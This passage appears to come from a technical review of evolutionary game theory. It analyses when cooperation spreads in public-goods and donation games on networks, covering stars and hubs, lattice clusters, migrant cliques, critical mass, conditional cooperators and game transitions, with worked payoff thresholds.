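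No player can have fewer than one effective neighbour, so the threshold cannot be below 1. On a wheel, where a hub is linked to every player on a surrounding ring, the threshold approaches 2 as the ring grows. Allen and colleagues constructed networks on which it approaches 1, even as the average number of neighbours grows without limit. Conditions on networks with hubs can thus be very favourable for cooperation, but contributions that destroy value do not spread by selection when every player has the same total amount of interaction.

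Frequent mutation also removes the hub's advantage. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) confirms that selection can favour producers of ff-goods when b < c, provided that mutations are rare. As mutations become more common, the producers' advantage shrinks to zero and then becomes slightly negative. On a star, the advantage depends on leaves resembling their hub. If mutation makes strategies nearly independent, a producing hub receives no more from its leaves than a non-producing one, but it still bears the cost of production.

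### From social goods to a shared pot

Sheng and colleagues regard the donation game as a harder social dilemma than the standard public-goods game, because it returns nothing to the contributor. For a single pot, one can convert between the two by treating what the contributor does not get back as the cost. A unit contributed to a group of G players gives the others r(G − 1)/G and costs the contributor 1 − r/G, so

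b/c = r(G − 1)/(G − r)

for r below G. In a group of five, r = 0.5 corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.44 and r = 3 to a ratio of 6. For every group size, b/c = 1 corresponds to r = 1, so "costs more than it returns" has the same meaning in both games.

Converting the threshold for one network game does not generally give the correct threshold for the other. On a large square lattice with death-birth updating, selection favours producers when b/c > 4, which converts to r > 2.5. That threshold is correct if players earn only from the group they host. In the usual game the threshold is higher, at 3.57, because contributions also benefit players two steps away, who compete with the contributor under death-birth updating.

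On a star, the groups differ in size and no single conversion applies, but the same method works with the pots themselves. Let each cooperator divide one unit equally among its pots and let players add up their payoffs. A leaf puts half a unit into its own pot, and the hub receives half of the proceeds, or r/4. Under pairwise comparison, the critical multiplication factor is

r* = 8(n + 1)(3n − 1)/((n − 1)(n² + 8n − 1)).

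On a star, the value of r above which selection favours cooperation falls below 1 once there are 19 leaves. With 99 leaves it is 0.23, whereas under a fixed cost per game it approaches 1.5 as the star grows. For a very large star with n leaves, it is about 24/n. Selection can therefore favour cooperation at any r above zero if the star is large enough.

In this case, contributions do return almost nothing. At r = 0.23 on a star with 99 leaves, a leaf gets back about 6% of what it contributes, and the whole population gets back 23%. The result requires both accumulated payoffs and an update rule under which the hub's payoff counts. If either is missing, the threshold for a large single star is 4, the same as under a fixed cost per game. Two linked stars, however, can have an r* below 1, at about 20/n, under death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs.

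The effect on the chance of takeover is again small. At r = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator on the star with 99 leaves has about a 1.02% chance of taking over, instead of 1%.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows what happens on a star with 99 leaves once everyone contributes. Each player pays a total of 1.

| Game | Hub | Each leaf | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| ff-good, b = 0.5 | +48.5 | −0.995 | −50 |
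| ff-good, b = 2 | +197 | −0.98 | +100 |
| Shared pots, r = 0.5 | +11.9 | −0.62 | −50 |
| Shared pots, r = 2 | +50.5 | +0.50 | +100 |

At b = 0.5, the ff-good moves wealth from the leaves to the hub and destroys half of what is contributed. Even at b = 2, where total wealth grows, each leaf loses nearly all it contributes. A leaf gains from full production only when b exceeds 99 times the cost. McAvoy and colleagues call it "harmful prosociality" when full production leaves the poorest players worse off than no production. This can occur even when b > c for ff-goods, but only when b < c for pp- and pf-goods.

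Shared pots spread the proceeds more widely, because every leaf receives part of what the others contribute to the hub's pot. Leaves gain from full cooperation once r exceeds about 1.33. Between 1 and 1.33, the population gains as a whole, but 99 of its 100 members lose. An r above 1 therefore does not guarantee that full cooperation benefits everyone on an unequal network.

More recent work also finds that cooperation and equality can conflict. In July 2026, Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, described a *Nature* study by Joshua Plotkin and colleagues, which found that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected people more. The study examined allocation rules, which determine how a group divides the gains from cooperation. According to Plotkin, a division of gains "can boost cooperation precisely by concentrating wealth". The ff-good on a star is an extreme example.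 Concentrating the benefits at the hub makes it worth imitating, and its imitators' contributions enrich it at their own expense.

### Whether to call it cooperation

McAvoy and colleagues call a behaviour prosocial whenever b and c are both positive, whichever is larger. An advantage of this definition is that it depends only on the act, in which a player pays a cost and others benefit, and not on the network. With a pf-good at b = 0.6c, for example, full production increases the total wealth of a star with 99 leaves but reduces that of an isolated pair. If only production that increases total wealth counted as cooperation, a leaf on the star would be cooperating and a member of the pair would not, although both pay the same cost to give one neighbour the same benefit. The leaves also copy the hub for the same reason whether b is above or below c.

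The public-goods game is usually defined more narrowly. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), a meta-analysis of experiments with human players, defines it as a game in which everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. When total costs exceed total benefits, no way of sharing the proceeds can make everyone better off. Cooperation that spreads under these conditions benefits the hub at the leaves' expense. The leaves lose more in total than the hub gains, so the hub could not compensate them all even if it gave away all its gains.

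The narrower definition is better for judging outcomes. On the star, an ff-good with b = 2c makes most players poorer, but the hub could repay the leaves and still be better off. With b = 0.5c, no division of the proceeds could make full production acceptable to everyone. "Cooperation" is still a reasonable name for the strategy in both cases, as long as readers don't take a low critical ratio as evidence that the players benefit from the strategy's spread.

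## How cooperation spreads from a population of defectors

On the star with 99 leaves, selection can favour a lone cooperator even though it dies out in about 99% of attempts. A cooperator surrounded by defectors is the only contributor to the pots it shares with them, so it usually earns less than they do. Imitation rarely helps it unless other cooperators are nearby. They may arrive by chance, mutation or migration, or a researcher may place them there.

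### How large a cluster must be

The payoff comparison used for a straight edge between cooperators and defectors also works for small clusters. The table applies it to a square lattice with groups of five, a fixed cost per game and accumulated payoffs. Each count again adds up the cooperators in all five of a player's groups.

| Cluster and position | Count for the cooperator | Count for the defector beside it | Cooperator leads when |
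|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, defector alongside | 7 | 4 | r > 8.33 |
| Pair, defector at either end | 7 | 3 | r > 6.25 |
| 2×2 block | 11 | 5 | r > 4.17 |
| 3×3 block, corner | 13 | 5 | r > 3.13 |
| 3×3 block, middle of a side | 16 | 7 | r > 2.78 |

A lone cooperator needs r > 8.33, while a 2×2 block of cooperators needs only half that. Each member of the block has exactly two cooperating neighbours. The lower threshold fits Flores and colleagues' simulations at r = 4, where cooperators with at most two cooperating neighbours always died out.

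An early lead does not guarantee that cooperators will keep spreading, because each newly converted player makes the edge of their cluster irregular. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, which simulates a two-player dilemma, gives a similar minimum size. In the range of payoffs it covers, a block of at least 3×3 cooperators always survives if it contains no defectors and has no stray cooperators near its edges.

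Blocks of cooperators are common when half the players start as cooperators and very rare when almost all start as defectors. On a lattice of 10,000 players, a random start with 50% cooperators contains on average about 625 complete 2×2 blocks and 20 complete 3×3 blocks, counting overlaps. With 10% cooperators, it contains on average one 2×2 block, and a 3×3 block appears in only one lattice out of 100,000. With 1%, a 2×2 block appears in only one lattice out of 10,000. Simulations that start with half cooperators therefore skip the hardest step, which is forming the first block.

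### Endurance and expansion

*Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* (Shigaki, Wang and colleagues, 2013) divides a lattice simulation into an enduring stage and an expanding stage. In the enduring stage, defectors exploit scattered cooperators, and the share of cooperators falls quickly until only compact clusters survive. In the expanding stage, cooperators at the edges of these clusters earn enough for neighbouring defectors to copy them.

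In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 players, each player copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. On a square lattice with four neighbours, cooperation did best when about 15% of players cooperated at the start. Most of the 100 runs ended in full defection when fewer players cooperated at the start, while cooperators and defectors always ended up coexisting when more did.

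Shigaki and colleagues attribute the disadvantage of a high starting share of cooperators to the number of clusters that survive the first stage. From a 15% start, a few clusters survive and have room to grow until they cover nearly the whole lattice. From an 85% start, many clusters survive and block each other's growth, leaving defectors trapped between them.

This result may depend on the copying rule, which is deterministic. In Flores and colleagues' public-goods simulations, where players compared themselves with one random neighbour, starting with half cooperators and half defectors did no worse than a single surviving cluster. Shigaki and colleagues' example was also an easy dilemma. Their r is the ratio of cost to benefit, so their value of 0.2 does not mean a low return. They found that more initial cooperators usually helped on networks with hubs, because the hubs were then more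 likely to be cooperators.

Other models require a minimum initial share of cooperators. Yang, Rong and Wang (2015), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, found that cooperators form a cluster spanning the system only when their initial share exceeds a threshold. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes a similar threshold in games where additional contributions can be worth more or less than earlier ones. Under some conditions, a population that starts above the threshold tends towards full cooperation, and one that starts below it tends towards full defection. The standard game has no such threshold in a large well-mixed population.

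### Where the first cooperators are

The outcome can depend on where cooperators start, even when their number is the same. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) compares three ways of placing cooperators in a two-player game where they start as half the population. For the payoffs it studies, random placement always led to very little cooperation. Giving well-connected players a higher chance of starting as cooperators sustained cooperation, but only when links were distributed unequally enough for hubs to control the network. Placing cooperators close together sustained cooperation on less unequal networks too, provided that nearby players were likely to be linked.

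*Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that cooperation on scale-free networks is most robust, and spreads faster, when cooperators start on the most connected nodes. If defectors occupy those nodes, cooperators form only small, isolated groups. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds that the long-run outcome on scale-free networks of groups also depends on where the first cooperators are.

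The most extreme example is in *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023), where cooperation spread from three players placed on hubs to about 2,000 of the 2,500 players (80%). However, players in this model also change which game they play, so the hubs do not explain the whole effect.

Placing cooperators on hubs shows what they can do with many neighbours, but not how often they would arise in such positions. Most players on a scale-free network have few neighbours, so a random mutation will usually affect one of them.

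### Mutation and movement

Cooperators can also find each other by moving. In *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, Helbing and Yu (2009) simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice where some sites were empty and every player started as a defector. Before deciding whether to copy a neighbour, a player tested the empty sites within a certain distance and moved to the best one if it expected a higher payoff there.

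The conditions were deliberately hostile to cooperation. In each step, 5% of players moved to a random site and received a new strategy, which was defection 95% of the time. A defector therefore had a 0.25% chance per step of becoming a cooperator this way, while a cooperator had a nearly 5% chance of becoming a defector. Defection prevailed for a very long time. Then a large enough cluster of cooperators formed by chance, and cooperation quickly spread to most of the population.

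This outbreak of cooperation occurred only when imitation was combined with purposeful movement. Movement helps because two cooperators both gain from being neighbours, whereas a defector gains from a neighbouring cooperator who would rather leave. When a defector enters a cluster, the cooperators around it can move away and regroup. Defectors then tend to end up at the edges of clusters, where they often copy cooperators who earn more.

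*Adaptive long-range migration promotes cooperation under tempting conditions* (2013) also starts with 100% defectors and relies on mutation to produce the first cooperators. Players move before they play and imitate, so a new cooperator may escape its defecting neighbours before it can copy them. It can survive alone in an empty area, and cooperation spreads once two such cooperators become neighbours.

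Both models assume that two cooperators earn more together than two defectors do. In the public-goods game with a fixed cost per game, this requires r > 1. If r is below 1, a cooperator would do better alone, so moving towards other cooperators would not help.

### Growing networks

Miller and Knowles let the population grow. Their networks began with three founders, and ten new players joined in each generation, each with links to two random members. Every newcomer was equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. Once the network reached 1,000 players, the model removed 2.5% of them, choosing each one as the player with the lowest payoff among about ten drawn at random. Newcomers then refilled the network, and the cycle continued for 20,000 generations.

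Without these removals, three defecting founders usually locked the population into defection. Suppose a cooperator joins two defectors in an otherwise defecting network at r = 4, and each of those defectors now has five neighbours. The newcomer gains 0.33 in its own group of three and loses 0.33 in each of the defectors' groups of six, a net loss of 0.33. Each of the two defectors earns 2 from the newcomer's contributions. The newcomer soon copies one of them, and the defectors lose that income. Miller and Knowles compare the result to a coral reef, with a dead core of defectors earning nothing and activity only at the edge where newcomers attach. Defectors could still predominate at r/G = 1, where a contributor in a group of average size gets back exactly what it puts in.

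Removals opened up this core, because defectors who earn nothing are likely to be among the poorest and so to be removed. In a follow-up study, *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique*, Miller and Knowles (2016) found that most runs with removals switched to cooperation at r/G = 0.8, or r = 4 with an average group size of five. The time of the switch varied widely, and some runs had not switched after 20,000 generations.

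Newcomers supply many of the cooperators in this model. At ten arrivals per generation, a full run brings in about 200,000 players, half of them cooperators. If payoffs had no influence, the population would drift towards 50% cooperation whatever the founders did. Cooperation well above one half is therefore evidence that selection helps cooperators. The 1/N benchmark for a single cooperator does not apply here. Full cooperation cannot last, since about five new defectors arrive in every generation.

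The comparison between networks with and without removals also does not separate two effects of removals. Without removals, the network fills up after about 100 generations, so only about 500 cooperators ever arrive. Removals eliminate poor defectors, but they also make room for about 99,500 more cooperators.

### A few migrants

In a cleaner test in the follow-up study, Miller and Knowles filled random networks with defectors, kept the population fixed, and let a small group of cooperators join at generation 300. These migrants were all linked to each other, but only one was linked to the existing network. Nobody else joined. Without migrants, there was no cooperation.

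Three migrants with two links to the network produced widespread cooperation when r/G exceeded about 0.7 (r = 3.5). In networks grown from three defectors, the threshold was about 0.6 (r = 3). At r/G = 0.8, when migrants were the only disturbance, the amount of cooperation varied between runs. When the model also removed poor players and added newcomers, all 25 runs switched to cooperation within 200 generations of the migrants' arrival.

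Two migrants with a single link had nearly the same effect, but one migrant did not. The payoffs at the point of contact explain why. The table gives these payoffs for the case where each defector the migrants link to ends up with five neighbours and these defectors are not linked to each other.

| Migrants | Links to defectors | Connecting migrant's payoff at r = 4 | Defector's payoff at r = 4 | Migrant leads when |
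|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | never |
| 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 2.00 | r > 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 3.33 | r > 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.73 | 3.07 | r > 2.31 |

A lone migrant with one link shares both of its pots with the same defector, so it earns 2 less than that defector at any r. A second migrant hosts a game that no defector can join, which gives the migrant linked to the defector income that the defector doesn't share. Miller and Knowles call this "back-up". The other migrants are also safe at first, because they have no defecting neighbours to copy.

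The three migrants can convert their first neighbour at r = 2.31, well below the 3.5 at which cooperation became widespread. Most of the difficulty must therefore come later, when the converted players have weaker support against other defectors.

This is one of the clearest examples of cooperation spreading from very few players, since three migrants make up about 0.3% of the population. But each contribution produced at least three and a half times its value for the group, and a contributor in a group of average size got back about 70% of what they put in.

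### Networks whose links change

*Public Goods Games on Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (Pichler and Shapiro, 2016) models a population that starts as 1,000 defectors with no links. Each player compares its total payoff with an aspiration based on its own past payoffs, rather than copying other players. A dissatisfied player may switch strategy, add a link to a random player or drop a link, each with a separate probability.

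Small random changes in satisfaction produce the first cooperators, so cooperation can start without a rare mutant. Every payoff and aspiration starts at zero, and the model's formulas imply that about 5 of the 1,000 defectors switch to cooperation in the first step.

At r = 4 and a moderately high aspiration, players quickly added links, but cooperation stayed low for thousands of steps. In the run that Pichler and Shapiro analyse most closely, cooperation rose sharply after about 15,000 steps and remained high on average, but it repeatedly collapsed, sometimes to almost zero. At r = 3 with the same aspiration, cooperation stayed low, while at r = 10 or more it was high for all aspiration settings.

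The collapses occur because players' aspirations catch up with what they earn. Players become less satisfied, and many switch to defection at about the same time. Payoffs then drop, dissatisfaction rises, and many switch back to cooperation. Full cooperation is not permanent in this model because players can return to defection even when none of their neighbors defect.

The network ended up with no hubs and hardly any clustering of cooperators, so the usual explanations for cooperation on networks mostly do not apply here. Groups also grew as players added links, so with r fixed at 4, contributors got back a smaller and smaller share of what they put in. In a group of 41, for example, they would get back less than a tenth. The model may therefore be an example of cooperation at a low r/G, although each contribution was still multiplied by four.

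Players can also act directly against free riders by breaking links with them. *Co-Evolution of Complex Network Public Goods Game under the Edges Rules* models this, with cooperators becoming better connected. It reports more cooperation at r = 2, whereas on fixed regular networks cooperation began only when r approached the number of neighbours.

### Removing the poorest players

If poor players are removed and not replaced, a population can end up with only cooperators without anyone changing strategy. Suppose, for the same straight edge on a square lattice, that r = 2 and everyone who earns less than 2.5 in a round is removed.

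| Player | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the edge | 2.2, removed | |
| Cooperator one row behind | 4.6 | 4 |
| Defector at the edge | 2.8 | 0, removed |
| Defector one row behind | 0.4, removed | |

The exploited cooperators disappear first. The defectors next to them have nobody left to exploit, so they disappear in the next round, along with any other remaining defectors. The surviving cooperators share pots only with each other, so the cascade stops.

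For every r above 1, some minimum payoff removes the defectors and spares the cooperators, as long as the region of cooperators is deep enough. This works on this lattice even when r/G is close to 0.2. When r is below 1, cooperators always earn less than defectors under a fixed cost per game, so no minimum payoff can remove only the defectors.

All the survivors of the cascade cooperate, but cooperation has not spread. In a population of 99% defectors, at least 99% of the players would disappear. Scattered cooperators would disappear too, because a lone cooperator earns −3 at r = 2.

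In *Coevolution of public goods game and networks*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2018) replaced any player whose total payoff fell below a "survival cost" with a newcomer who had random links and a random strategy. Players did not imitate each other. The 2,000 players started on a random network with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and each cooperator divided a one-unit contribution among its games.

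With four neighbours on average, cooperators made up less than half the population at r = 3 and a survival cost of 0.6, over 70% at r = 6 and a cost of 2.8, and over 90% at r = 15 and a cost of 9.2. Raising that last cost from 9.2 to 9.4 reduced their share to about 60%, because many cooperators then failed the test too. Cooperators were a majority only when r exceeded the average number of neighbours, k. Ren and colleagues calculate a slightly stricter condition, r > k + 1, above which a contribution in a group of average size returns more to the contributor than they put in.

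Removal helps so little because newcomers link to random players, which breaks up any separation between cooperators and defectors. The model also does little to explain how cooperation could start, because in a population of defectors everyone would earn zero, fail to cover any positive survival cost and be replaced, and about half of the replacements would be cooperators.

### Claims of full cooperation at an r near zero

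No published study appears to show full cooperation spreading across a graph from mostly defectors at an r near zero. The closest claim about low returns is in *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* (2010), which reports that cooperators can survive at very low multiplication factors. But they started as half the population and ended as only a moderate share of it. The game was also different, because a group needed a minimum number of cooperators to obtain the full benefit.

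*Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection* (2011) gives an even lower figure, with cooperators surviving down to 0.17. This must be the normalised factor r/G, not r, because r is above 1 throughout the paper. The simulations again started with half cooperators and half defectors, and successful players received more than an equal share of the pot. As the title indicates, defectors survived too.

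The table compares these results with the models above in which r has its usual meaning.

| Study | Graph | Start | What helps cooperators | Return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Knowles, removals | Random, then changing | All defectors | Half of newcomers cooperate; poor players removed | r = 4 | Most runs switch to cooperation |
| Miller and Knowles, migrants | Random, fixed | Three linked cooperators, the rest defectors | Migrants support each other | r above 3.5 | Widespread cooperation |
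| Pichler and Shapiro | Changing links | All defectors | Dissatisfied players switch | r = 4 | High but unstable |
| Ren and colleagues | Changing links | Half cooperators | Half of newcomers cooperate; poor players removed | r above k | More than half cooperate |
| *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation* | Regular | Half cooperators | Benefit depends on a minimum number | Very low r | Moderate share survives |
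| *Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection* | Three types | Half cooperators | Unequal sharing | r/G = 0.17 | Some survive |

On a fixed scale-free network, Manfredi and colleagues do report a complete takeover by cooperators, but at r = 4 or more.

With a fixed cost per game, cooperators cannot take over at r < 1 under the copying rule that Miller and Knowles use, because players never copy anyone who earns less. Under rules that allow mistakes, cooperators have a small chance. By the calculation for r = 0, ten cooperators on a regular graph of 1,000 players would take over about once in 210,000 runs at δ = 0.01 with average payoffs. To reach full cooperation much more often, a simulation would need some other source of help, such as newcomers, mutation in favour of cooperation or a different payoff rule. Even the mild social pressure that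 starts cooperation in Korman and Vacus's *On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons* is a change of this kind.

A fixed cost per individual allows a lower r*, which can be close to zero on a large star, although defectors still win nearly every time.

Miller and Knowles, Pichler and Shapiro, and Ren and colleagues did not run their full procedures in a well-mixed population as a control, so their results do not show how much of the cooperation is due to the network. A control would matter most where newcomers or random switching keep supplying cooperators, because that supply would maintain some cooperation even in random groups.

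## Changes to the game that sustain cooperation at very low returns

When members share the pot equally and cooperators contribute a fixed amount to each game, selection cannot favour cooperation at any r below 1. Several models sustain cooperation at unusually low r by changing the game. In some of them, however, r no longer measures the same thing, because a contribution may bring its contributor far more than r/G by completing a project or leading others to contribute.

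### A minimum number of contributors

In *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc let a group produce its benefit only if the number of contributors reaches a threshold, called the critical mass. Every member then receives r, and further contributions add nothing. If the group falls short, nobody receives anything and contributors lose what they contributed. Their example is a bridge, which a community cannot build without enough supporters.

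With a critical mass of one, a single contribution is enough to benefit the whole group. At r = 2 in a group of five, if one member contributes 1, every member, including the contributor, receives 2, for a total of 10. In the ordinary game, the same contribution would produce a total of 2, of which the contributor would receive 0.4.

This is why scattered cooperators can survive. On a square lattice, a lone cooperator contributes to all five of its groups and earns 5r − 5. A neighbouring defector belongs to two of those groups and earns 2r. The cooperator earns more when r > 5/3 (about 1.67), compared with r > 8.33 in the ordinary game.

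Cooperators' advantage shrinks as they become more common, because defectors then have more groups that are already supplied. A defector with four supplied groups earns 4r, so a cooperator earns more only when r is above 5. A defector with all five groups supplied earns 5 more than any cooperator. Cooperators therefore lose their advantage as they spread, which keeps their share small or moderate, and selection cannot produce full cooperation at any r.

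Szolnoki and Perc report that some cooperators survive at "extremely low" multiplication factors, but the payoffs limit how low the factor can be. Two neighbours on this lattice always share two groups, so a cooperator can earn at most 3r − 5 more than a neighbouring defector, whatever the critical mass. Below r = 1.67 (r/G = 0.33), every cooperator earns less than the defectors next to it, and cooperation eventually dies out.

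A larger critical mass makes it harder for lone cooperators but can help clusters. The table compares payoffs on the square lattice.

| Critical mass in a group of five | Lone cooperator leads when | Cooperator at a straight edge leads when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r > 1.67 | r > 5 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | never | r > 1.67 |
| 5 | never | r > 5 |
| None (ordinary game) | r > 8.33 | r > 2.27 |

With a critical mass of two to four, a cooperator at the edge of a large cluster belongs to four successful groups, while the defector facing it belongs to only one. The simulations show a similar pattern in groups of 25 at r/G = 0.6, where cooperators die out in the ordinary game. A moderate share of cooperators survived with a critical mass of 2, and cooperators took over most of the lattice with 17. With 22, they disappeared within about 100 rounds because very few groups contained enough of them. Contributions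 were still valuable in these simulations, since r was 15.

Only part of the original dilemma remains. If r is above 1 and a group is one contributor short of the critical mass, a player who contributes gains more than they give up. Otherwise, a further contribution is wasted. With a critical mass of one, full cooperation is not the best outcome, because five players contribute to something that one could have supplied.

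### Contributing only when others are willing

*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) kept the ordinary pot and changed the strategies. A conditional cooperator of type j contributes to a group only if at least j other members are willing to cooperate. Everyone except an outright defector counts as willing, even a conditional cooperator who ends up contributing nothing. Type 0 is the ordinary cooperator. In a group of five, type 4 is the most cautious and contributes only if the group contains no defectors.

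An approximate threshold for each type comes from a half-finished row of cooperators along the edge of a cluster. The last cooperator in the row belongs to groups with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cooperators, and the defector next to it to groups with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If all the cooperators are of type j, they contribute only in groups that contain more than j of them. Their payoffs are then

cooperator: (r/5) × ((j + 1) + … + 5) − (5 − j)

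defector: (r/5) × ((j + 1) + … + 4).

The two sums differ only by the group of five cooperators, which is worth r. The cooperator pays for this advantage with 5 − j contributions, so it leads when r > 5 − j. For groups of G players, the critical value is

r = G − j.

The formula gives a minimum r of 5 for ordinary cooperators, although in simulations they survive down to 3.75. It correctly predicts that more cautious types can survive at lower r. For type 4 it gives a minimum of 1, and in the simulations these players eliminated the defectors even as r approached 1.

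Type 4 players succeed because they never contribute to a group that contains a defector. Suppose they face defectors across a straight edge at r = 1.05. A type 4 player at the edge contributes only to the group hosted by the player behind it and earns 0.05. One a row further back contributes to four groups and earns 0.20. The defectors earn nothing. In the simulations, a layer of mostly inactive cooperators formed around the defectors and enclosed them in shrinking "bubbles".

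Among type 4 players, the original dilemma disappears. If one member of a cooperating group defects, the other four stop contributing to that group, and the defector loses r − 1. Defecting therefore leaves a player worse off whenever r exceeds 1, even if r/G is tiny. In a group of 100, the most cautious type would need an r just above 1, so each unit contributed would return only about a hundredth of a unit directly to its contributor.

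The simulations started with many players willing to cooperate. When type 4 competed only with defectors, each made up half of the initial population. When all six strategies competed, only a sixth of the initial players were defectors. At low r, the defectors first eliminated the less cautious cooperators and then lost to type 4.

Type 4 players would find it much harder to take over if only a few were present at the start. A lone type 4 player among defectors never contributes, so it earns zero like everyone else and can spread only by chance. On a lattice of 40,000 players, a random half-and-half start contains about 1,250 groups made up entirely of type 4 players. If only 1% of players start as type 4, about one lattice in 250,000 would contain even one such group. But type 4 players never earn less than defectors when r is above 1, so under pairwise comparison on a regular graph, their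 chance of taking over is at least their starting share, here 1%.

In random groups of five, type 4 players have a small average advantage even in a well-mixed population, although Szolnoki and Perc argue that the mechanism cannot work there because nearly every group would contain a defector. If a fraction x of the population is type 4 and the rest defect, type 4 players earn (r − 1)x⁴ more than defectors on average. At r = 1.05, this is about 0.003 when x is one half and practically zero when x is 1%. The network mainly helps by bringing type 4 players together.

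### Larger shares for successful players

In *Success-driven distribution of public goods promotes cooperation but preserves defection*, Perc (2011) changed how groups divide the pot. Each player receives an equal share multiplied by its own factor M, which starts at 1. Whenever a player passes its strategy to a neighbour, the player's M rises by a fixed amount and the neighbour's falls by the same amount.

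The stronger this effect, the lower the multiplication factor at which some cooperators survived. On the square lattice, the threshold r/G = 0.17 corresponds to r = 0.85, although Perc describes the model as requiring r > 1.

The usual argument that r must exceed 1 fails here because it assumes equal shares. In one setting of the model, most values of M were near −2.5 or 2.5. A negative M means a player loses money when others in its group contribute. At r = 0.85, a cooperator with M = 2.5 earns 1.125 in a group of five cooperators, while a defector with M = −2.5 loses 1.7 in a group with four cooperators. So an unsuccessful defector can envy a successful cooperator even though contributions as a whole cost more than they return.

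The rule also makes r a less reliable measure of a group's returns, because M averages 1 over the whole population but not necessarily within each group. Five players who each have M = 2.5 would receive two and a half times the ordinary pot, as if their r were 2.1 instead of 0.85.

Players still gain by free riding. M cannot exceed the group size, so at r = 0.85 even the most favoured player gets back at most 85% of its own contribution. If everyone cooperated, players would lose 0.15 per game on average.

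Cooperation was also only partial. In the ordinary game with the same noise, cooperators eliminate defectors at about r/G = 1.1. With even a very weak success effect, they needed r/G of about 1.5, or r = 7.5. Just below that value, roughly one defector survived among a million cooperators. This defector had the highest possible M, while its four neighbours had the lowest and so could not outscore it. Unequal sharing thus helped cooperators survive but raised the return they needed to eliminate defectors.

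### Layers with different returns

People take part in several social settings at once, and success in one may influence whom they copy in another. Battiston, Perc and Latora modelled this in *Determinants of public cooperation in multiplex networks* (2017), using several network layers of the same 10,000 players. Each player has four neighbours in every layer and may cooperate in one layer while defecting in another. Players compare total payoffs across all layers but copy a neighbour's strategy only in the layer where they meet.

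The simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors in each layer. When all layers had the same r and exactly the same links, the threshold for cooperators to survive fell from 3.75 with one layer to 3.25 with two and 2.35 with ten. When no link appeared in more than one layer, the threshold stayed at 3.75 however many layers there were.

Shared links help because clusters of cooperators can form among the same players in several layers. When a cooperator does well in one layer, its neighbours there are also its neighbours in another, where they may copy its strategy too. If the links differ, its success in one layer depends on players whom its neighbours in the other never meet. With two layers, the benefit dropped sharply once the overlap fell below about a quarter, which corresponds to rewiring 60% of the links in one layer.

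Layers with different values of r could also support each other. When the two layers had identical links, cooperators survived somewhere in the system if the two values averaged more than 3.25. This rule held only while neither value exceeded 3.75, so the lower value could be no less than about 2.75.

The original simulations do not support how Battiston, Frasca and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks*. They write that cooperation can survive in all layers even if one of them has an extremely low r. An r of 2.75 is lower than cooperation requires in a single layer, but a contributor still gets back 55% of each unit. Raising the r of the richer layer further did not sustain cooperation in the poorer one. When one layer had an r above 6 and the other an r below 3.75, everyone cooperated in the first and defected in the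 second.

Each layer keeps the ordinary payoffs, so the original dilemma remains, which may be why the gains are modest. Full cooperation in both layers still required an r above about 6 in each, and overlapping links did not lower that threshold.

### Games that respond to behaviour

Another way to link a poor game to a richer one is to let players' behaviour determine which game they play next. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, studied pairs of neighbours who switch between two donation games. A cooperator gives up c in either game, and its partner gains b₁ in the richer game but only b₂ in the poorer one. The pair plays the richer game in the next round if both cooperate, and the poorer one otherwise.

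On a large regular graph with k neighbours per player, death-birth updating and weak selection favour cooperation if

b₁/c > k − ((k − 1)/2) × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

Without switching, the condition would be b₁/c > k. With k = 100 neighbours and c = 1, a difference of 1 between the two benefits lowers the threshold for b₁ from 100 to 50.5. Cooperation can therefore be favoured by selection even if selection would oppose it in either game alone.

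Under pairwise comparison, neither donation game alone favours cooperation. Switching between the games can favour it if b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than 2c, regardless of how large the two benefits are. Su and colleagues explain that two cooperators then earn more from each other than a defector earns by exploiting a cooperator. The richer game rewards mutual cooperation, so the original dilemma no longer holds over time.

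Reversing the switch, so that mutual cooperation leads to the poorer game and one-sided defection to the richer one, would raise the threshold in the same example to 150.5. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) finds that a switch that rewards mutual cooperation helps cooperation in the donation game but hinders it in the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner.

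*Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (Wei, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test for the public-goods game. Its 1,000 players belong to randomly formed groups. Each group plays either a rich or a poor version of the game, and is more likely to play the rich version next if more of its members cooperate. At the start, half of the players cooperate and half of the groups play the rich version.

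When the poor game could not sustain cooperation alone, cooperation survived only if the other game was sufficiently richer. In one example with groups of three, the poor game had an r/G of 0.80 (r = 2.40). Making groups more sensitive to defection increased cooperation when the rich game's r/G was 0.89 (r = 2.67), but made cooperation collapse when it was 0.86 (r = 2.58), even though a single game in groups of three could sustain cooperation at about 0.825. A game that sustains cooperation on its own may therefore still fail to support a poorer one.

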